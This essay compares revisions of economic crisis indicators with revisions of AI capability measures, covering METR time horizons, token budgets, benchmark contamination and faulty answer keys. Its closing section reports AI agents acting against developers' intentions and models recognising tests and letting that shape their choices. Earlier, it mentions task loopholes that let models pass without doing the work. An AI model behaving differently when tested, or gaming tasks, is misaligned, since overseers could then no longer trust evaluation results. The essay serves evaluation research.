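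A more serious problem is that economists chose the lines and the filter's setting partly because they worked well for past crises, so success on many of the same crises is less impressive. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much more flexible trend predicted crises best. There are also few crises to learn from, generally two or fewer per country since 1980. In emerging economies, the gap was barely better than chance at predicting crises more than three years ahead.

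The gap also gave no warning of some crises. The table shows averages from the Committee's data and the buffer the formula gives for the final year.

| Crisis | Gap three years before | Gap one year before | Buffer one year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2008 | 37.6 | 53.2 | 2.5% |
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 2.5% |
| Spain, 1993 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −4.8 | 1.2 | 0% |
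| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −11.2 | 0% |
| Japan, 2008 | −9.6 | −6.3 | 0% |

The result for the Netherlands depends on the data used. The Committee's guide put the gap at 19.5 points in the year before the 2008 crisis, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that it signalled trouble much earlier, from 1998 to 2004. The results may differ because the guide counted only lending by Dutch banks and similar institutions.

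Even if revisions don't affect a trigger's accuracy, they can make the trigger harder to defend. Josefine Quast argues that a regulator loses credibility when the number behind its decision keeps changing, because the original requirement becomes harder to justify. Using the trigger also makes its accuracy harder to test. If the extra capital prevents crises, high gaps will no longer be followed by crises, and the indicator will look less accurate.

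### Discretion around the guide

The Basel Committee never intended regulators to apply the formula automatically. They must calculate the guide and publish it regularly, but it "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions. For example, they might disregard a gap that has widened only because GDP fell. The Committee also considered revisions to credit and GDP statistics manageable because officials could allow for them, but Edge and Meisenzahl found that those revisions are small. The larger problem is the trend, which the Committee warned captures turning points poorly. It told regulators to form their own view of how much credit an economy can sustain.

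Regulators also look at many figures besides the credit gap. By 2014 the Bank of England was using 18 core indicators, including the gap, and Norway, Switzerland and India had each added a few of their own, mostly on property markets. Considering other indicators might have prevented a buffer increase during the 2001 recession, but Edge and Meisenzahl point out that officials who believed the gap's warning could still have raised the buffer to prepare banks for losses. Discretion also makes it easier to put off an unpopular increase, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expect strong political resistance to raising the buffer in a recession.

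### A buffer that does not wait for the signal

More recently, many regulators have begun requiring a buffer before they see signs of a boom. They set a "positive neutral" rate, which banks must meet when risks are neither low nor high, much as an AI developer might keep some safeguards on by default. Regulators can still raise the buffer in a boom, and they release it when a shock arrives. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted such a rate or were introducing one. One of their reasons is that regulators who are uncertain about risk can require too little capital or act too late.

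Another reason is that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England announced a neutral rate of 1% in 2016, but released the buffer that July after the vote to leave the European Union. It later rebuilt the buffer to 1% and cut it to zero again in March 2020, when the pandemic began. A credit gap could not have predicted either event. Sweden also cut its buffer in March 2020, from 2.5% to zero, and the good results led it to adopt a neutral rate of 2%. According to the Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*, banks may hesitate to let their capital fall below a required level but be more willing to lend once regulators explicitly lower that level.

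A regulator must still choose the size of the neutral buffer, but it can do so without judging whether a boom is under way. The Dutch central bank based its 2% rate mainly on past losses, which reached €12 billion for the country's banks between 2007 and 2016. Britain's rate has also been 2% since July 2023. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The 2010 guide caps the buffer at 2.5%, so it would have set too small a buffer even though its signal was correct.

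Ten of the 17 target rates had taken effect by mid-2024. The Committee's timetable of November 2024 scheduled the other seven for 2025 and 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Neutral rate | Date scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1% | January 2025 |
| Latvia | 1% | June 2025 |
| Hungary | 1% | July 2025 |
| South Africa (proposed) | 1% | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2% | September 2026, after 1% from September 2025 |
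| Spain | 1% | October 2026 |
| Greece | 0.5% | October 2026, after 0.25% from October 2025 |

These are rates for normal conditions, and the actual requirement can be lower. Hong Kong reached its neutral rate of 1% in April 2024 and cut the buffer to 0.5% that October to support lending. It had first changed its law, which had allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive. Other countries with similar laws may face the same obstacle.

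The main drawback of a neutral buffer is that banks hold the extra capital even in years when nothing goes wrong. Studies that Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite suggest that each percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2%, so a neutral rate of 1 or 2% might lower it by 0.1 to 0.4%. The same literature finds that better-capitalised banks raise output in the long run. Britain and the Netherlands reduced other requirements to keep total required capital roughly unchanged, but most jurisdictions did not.

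Regulators can limit the reduction in lending by choosing when to introduce the buffer. The large reductions that Edge and Meisenzahl reported came from imposing a buffer of 2 percentage points at the bottom of a recession. The Netherlands and Sweden each introduced a buffer of the same size in two steps over two years. With that much notice, profitable banks can meet the requirement from retained earnings and have less reason to cut lending.

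## METR's time horizon and its revisions in 2026

METR's time horizon estimates are the closest equivalent in AI to the economists' archive of old data. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. METR has published time horizons for dozens of models since March 2025 and keeps the old estimates online beside the new ones, so anyone can compare the figure a decision-maker would have seen with a later figure for the same model.

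### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models at the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

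METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to models. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in its early 2026 set and used an expert's estimate for those.

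Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each model has two fitted parameters: the time horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$, which sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 120 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

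The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or 30 minutes in this example. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Anyone who defines a trigger as a time horizon therefore has to state the success rate as well as the length.

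A 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a time horizon below a two-hour threshold may still complete some longer tasks every time. The time horizon also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. When METR tried the method on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

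### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of tasks with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system built by the UK AI Security Institute.

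Versions 1.0 and 1.1 are two vintages of METR's time horizon estimates. METR re-estimated 14 models and listed the old and new figures side by side for seven of them. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
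| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| November 2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| March 2023 version of GPT-4 | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |

The large percentage falls in GPT-4's time horizon probably reflect smaller changes in its estimated ability than they suggest. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily outside that range. Small differences in ability therefore produce large differences in the measured horizon within that range, and raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

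### A two-hour trigger and o3

Suppose a rule had required stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of at least two hours. METR added OpenAI's o3 to its chart in April 2025. The version 1.0 estimate of 94 minutes would not have triggered the rule, but the version 1.1 estimate of 121 minutes would have. If we treat version 1.1 as final, the rule would have missed o3, and nobody could have identified the error for nine months. By then the rule would already have applied to GPT-5, which was above two hours in both versions. GPT-5's revision of 76 minutes was nearly three times as large as o3's, but it would not have changed the decision.

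The later verdict on o3 depends on a single minute. METR also ran o3 on each combination of tasks and software, to see how much the change of software mattered:

| o3's horizon (minutes) | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 tasks | 94 | 78 |
| Version 1.1 tasks | 116 | 119 |

None of these four estimates reaches 120, even though the 119 comes from the same tasks and software as the published 121. The comparison also shows how hard it is to attribute a revision to one cause. Changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 with the new. METR attributes most of the changes across models to the tasks and to chance, and a relatively small share to the software. But it found that o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the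 old tasks with Vivaria, the old software, probably because they were sensitive to how the software prompted them.

### METR's defence

METR responds to concerns about these revisions by saying that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is true of six of the seven models in the table. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The stated margins of some output-gap models were far less reliable.

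Still, this is a fairly easy test to pass. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. But versions 1.0 and 1.1 share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Their estimates should therefore differ by less than the intervals allow.

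The intervals would have been more useful to someone deciding about o3 than the estimate of 94 minutes. The interval ran from 48 to 165 minutes in version 1.0 and from 74 to 201 minutes in version 1.1, so neither version could establish whether o3's time horizon was above or below two hours.

One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The author considers the paper's most important results to be the long-run growth rate and the forecast based on it, which don't require an exact horizon for any one model. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a trigger depends on the level for one particular model, which is what METR measures least precisely.

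### The March 2026 correction

METR's next revision corrected an error in its curve fitting and involved no new tasks or test runs. METR had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularization. The penalty kept $\beta$ small, so the fitted $h$ and $\beta$ were not the values that best matched the results. This made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

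METR removed the penalty on March 3, 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Eleven days earlier, it had added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction lowered that estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, which would no longer meet a 12-hour threshold.

### An eight-hour trigger and Claude Opus 4.6

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. The table compares some of the results for Opus 4.6 with a hypothetical eight-hour line. METR or Metavert reported all of these results directly except 8 hours 20 minutes, which follows from METR's percentages.

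| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Eight-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First published | about 14 h 30 min | Fires |
| Corrected in March | 11 h 59 min | Fires |
| Corrected, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | Fires |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | Does not fire |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Does not fire |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | Does not fire |

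About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%. The larger drop looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most.

Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR suspects that the high scores are real and that a few tasks have a lot of influence on the result. Both task sets are defensible, so a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could report either answer in good faith. This is a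 reason to name the task set when writing the trigger.

The choice of curve matters almost as much. METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, but when it held out each family of tasks in turn and predicted the results, a single slope for all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the single slope predicts better than METR's standard method, and improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. The method that predicts better puts Opus 4.6 only about 20 minutes above the line.

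The task lengths also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as unusually high early estimates of the output gap tended to contain positive errors. A strong model that passes these overestimated tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

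To estimate how errors in the task lengths affect the horizon, METR added extra random errors, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no errors. The extrapolation reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, because adding errors of a realistic size sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Human times can also bias the horizon downward because METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Their attempts suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It also finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

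### The growth rate changed too

A developer that needs months to prepare safeguards has to forecast when its models will cross a line, and for that it needs the growth rate. METR's estimates of how long the horizon takes to double were:

| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

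METR did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so the two figures for the whole period rely on the same early data. The doubling time since 2023 fell because the estimated horizons of the older models in that period went down and those of the newer ones went up. Going from a two-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes two doublings, or 330 days at the old rate and 262 at the new one. A developer planning with version 1.0 would therefore have expected to have about ten weeks more than under version 1.1.

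METR notes that the new doubling time is just within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old doubling time is outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, which would mean version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. Some of the faster growth may also come from GPT-4's lower horizons, which are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that minutes are a poor guide to difficulty.

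Economists found that growth in output was easier to measure than the output gap, and the growth rate of the time horizon may likewise be easier to measure than its level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, varying the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon without changing the trend. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so the growth rate is less robust to the choice of tasks than to errors in the human times.

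### Why errors grow near the ceiling

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon well when it has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, but for the strongest models it had few longer ones. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and version 1.1 has none longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the available tasks, METR has to estimate its horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data.

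Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula for $p$ gives its horizon:

$$h = 4 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The horizon is about 9 hours with a slope of 1 and about 16 hours with a slope of 0.6. The slope depends partly on how the model does on very easy tasks, so better performance on those tasks can lower the horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be so flat to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

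The confidence intervals widen at the same time, mostly upwards. Earlier intervals typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. Under version 1.0, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, which the additional long tasks in version 1.1 reduced to 2.3 times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally and says capability levels are very hard to tell apart in this range.

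On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, where it reportedly reached at least 16 hours. METR also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." This rules out a trigger at 24 hours, for example, on version 1.1, because a reading of 20 or 30 hours would not show which side of the line a model was on. A trigger based on the difference between two models wouldn't solve the problem, because the test cannot reliably measure that difference when both models are beyond its range. A developer using this test would need to set the line well below 16 hours, or treat any reading above 16 as having crossed every higher line until a test with longer tasks was ready.

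METR says that it doesn't test every model and that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Months after the notice appeared, the chart still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A rule tied to METR's published estimates would therefore need to specify what happens while a model doesn't have one.

### METR's position in late 2026

METR published a new update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week on the new measure,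 and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the 16 hours above which METR had called its measurements unreliable in May.

METR also tested work that a program cannot easily grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't establish that a model can do research that depends on judgement, and a developer worried about automated AI research would need to measure that ability separately.

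The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but they also create another version of the measurement. An eight-hour threshold chosen with version 1.1 may correspond to a different level of ability on the new tasks, and a developer can find out only by running some of the same models on both sets of tasks.

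## Scores that moved after publication: elicitation, contamination and faulty questions

METR's time horizons changed in 2026 mainly because METR changed its tasks and statistical methods. Scores on other tests have moved because testers let a model work for longer, because the model had seen the answers in training, or because the answer key was wrong.

### The same model with a larger budget

A model working on a long task writes out its reasoning, runs commands and reads the results. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and stop the model after a set number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate how fast models' hacking skills were improving. *More compute, more capability* reports AISI's results after it raised the limit.

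The results use a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The first increase is 500%, whereas the largest upward revision among the METR estimates given earlier was 55%, for GPT-5. If a developer had set a trigger at two hours, the first model would have been far below it with the smaller budget and at twice the trigger with the larger one.

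Like any score from limited elicitation, a score measured with a small token budget is a lower bound on what the model can do. In AISI's main set of hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Across its own tasks and METR's, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed:

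$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \quad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1$$

A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If the token budget were the only limit, 20 times as many tokens would let a model finish tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The measured horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, so the models were probably limited by ability as well as tokens.

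AISI knew that its usual limit understated what models can do. It kept the limit because models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and because a common limit makes models comparable. A low limit is reasonable for comparing models, but a developer checking whether a model is dangerous would want the higher figure.

### Which tests respond to a larger budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five tests with higher token limits than usual. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told whether its answers were right.

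The table shows average gains in percentage points, except that the budget gain for HealthBench uses that test's own scale.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain from raised limit | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
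| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, because a model with more tokens also has room for more submissions. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the usual limits were already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, though, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual limit.

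Scores also depend on which of a model's answers count. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most tests. Counting any right answer suits hacking, where an attacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt worked. It suits laboratory advice less well, since a novice with ten different protocols may have no way to tell which is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not.

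### Why the gap widens after release

After a model's release, the price of tokens falls, so many more people can afford a budget that once only a well-funded tester could. Users also build better tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed early examples in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), including web browsing, better prompts and picking the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any further training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

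Those results came from much weaker models, and a tool that helped them may add little now. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 did worse with the web, solving 21 problems instead of 26, largely because it made a sign error early in a linked set of problems. Each agent had one run per condition, so chance could explain these differences. Chandra and colleagues think the models had memorised much of the physics literature and had little need to look it up.

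Fixed budgets also tend to understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The choice of budget therefore affects estimates of how fast capabilities are growing, as well as estimates of their level. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so each doubling takes about five-eighths as long.

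Errors in human task times had little effect on METR's growth rate, but an error that grows with a model's ability changes the trend. AISI's growth estimate had also changed before it raised the limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute as saying its newer estimate of the doubling time was around half the eight months it had given in November 2025.

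Testers sometimes raise a limit because models keep hitting it, which creates a new vintage of scores. The research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, increased the benchmark's token budget tenfold in November 2025 for this reason. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Anyone comparing one of these with an older model that Epoch AI did not rerun would be comparing scores from different token budgets.

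### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in public software projects. The model sees the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after having three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended that other developers do the same.

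OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

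In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

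OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, so the true share could be higher.

The faulty problems also helped expose contamination, since a model is unlikely to meet an unstated requirement by guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not explicitly list as a requirement. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software it was repairing.

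OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, trying new approaches over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some problems. For one problem, Gemini reproduced both when given little more than the identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not establish how many points this added to their scores. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning might not use it in an ordinary test. OpenAI found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, but did not estimate what the scores would have been without that exposure.

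### The replacement test

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents reviewed the problems and a researcher, making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken. A separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

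A score of 80.3% is higher than a model could reach by solving only the sound problems. It means about 587 passes, but the agents' review found only 531 sound problems, so at least 56 passes came from broken ones. The engineers counted more broken problems, which raises that minimum to 105. Some tests were too loose and accepted incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in about 30 problems according to the agents and about 69 according to the engineers, too few by either count to explain all the passes on broken problems. In the other cases, the model probably met a requirement it had not been told about, either by guessing well or from memory.

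Faulty problems may also partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points when they raised the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro. More tokens won't necessarily help a model find a function name that exists only in a hidden test. When a score stops rising with budget, testers need to check the unsolved problems for faults before concluding that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

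### Right answers marked wrong

Answer keys can be wrong even for mathematics problems, which have definite answers. FrontierMath had 350 problems, written and checked by expert mathematicians. The second version, released on June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, leaving 338. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

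A smaller correction in January 2026 raised the scores of models that were already among the strongest, which are the models most likely to be near a capability threshold. It concerned two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, where each problem is worth about two percentage points. For one problem, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading program, re-marked the old answers, and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

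The experts who supplied the problems for the physics test also made mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally missed. They then found subtle errors in the original solutions to all of those other problems, and Astra's answers proved right once the experts had corrected their work. Each problem is worth two points, so three uncorrected errors would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%, level with Opus 5.5.

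Checks like this tend to raise scores. Reviewers who look only at answers marked wrong can find correct answers that deserved credit, but they can't find wrong answers that received it. This matters little when the answer is a long number, because a wrong answer would be marked right only if it matched the key by accident or repeated the expert's mistake. It matters more in programming, where a loose test can accept an incomplete fix. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find loose tests. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro screened the whole public set and found dozens of loose tests.

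### Large errors that cancel

These errors affect a score in opposite directions:

$$\text{score} = \text{true ability} - \text{points hidden} + \text{points inflated}$$

Small budgets, overly strict tests and wrong answer keys lower a model's score, while leaked answers and loose tests raise it. If later work corrects all of these problems, the score changes by the points they had taken away minus the points they had added.

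SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of error. If the 31 almost impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 faulty ones, and it solved them from memory, an equally able model that had never seen the answers would have failed all 82 and lost up to 16.4 points. Contamination would have given GPT-5.2 back 6.2 of those points, and it may have gained more on sound problems it had seen.

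In an invented case, a small budget and strict tests lower a model's score by 12 points, while leaked answers raise it by 11. Correcting both raises the score by one point, so the developer might conclude that the first score was accurate. But the next model may have cleaner training data. If leaked answers add only 2 points to its score and the budget and tests still remove 12, the score will be 10 points too low, and the developer will have no reason from past experience to expect such a large error.

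Errors that cancel on average can still be large for any one model. If the hidden and inflated points vary independently from model to model, each with a standard deviation of 8, the standard deviation of the net error is

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

even when the average error is zero.

Corrections also rarely arrive together. Suppose a model first scores 54 against a safety threshold of 60. Retesting with a larger budget raises the score to 66 in the spring, and an audit for leaked answers lowers it to 55 in the autumn. The net change is one point, but a developer who acted on each new score would have added safeguards in the spring and removed them in the autumn.

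### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently from how it would in ordinary use if it suspects that it is being tested. Tests of behaviour are important because AI agents still sometimes act against their developers' intentions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

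A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the results.

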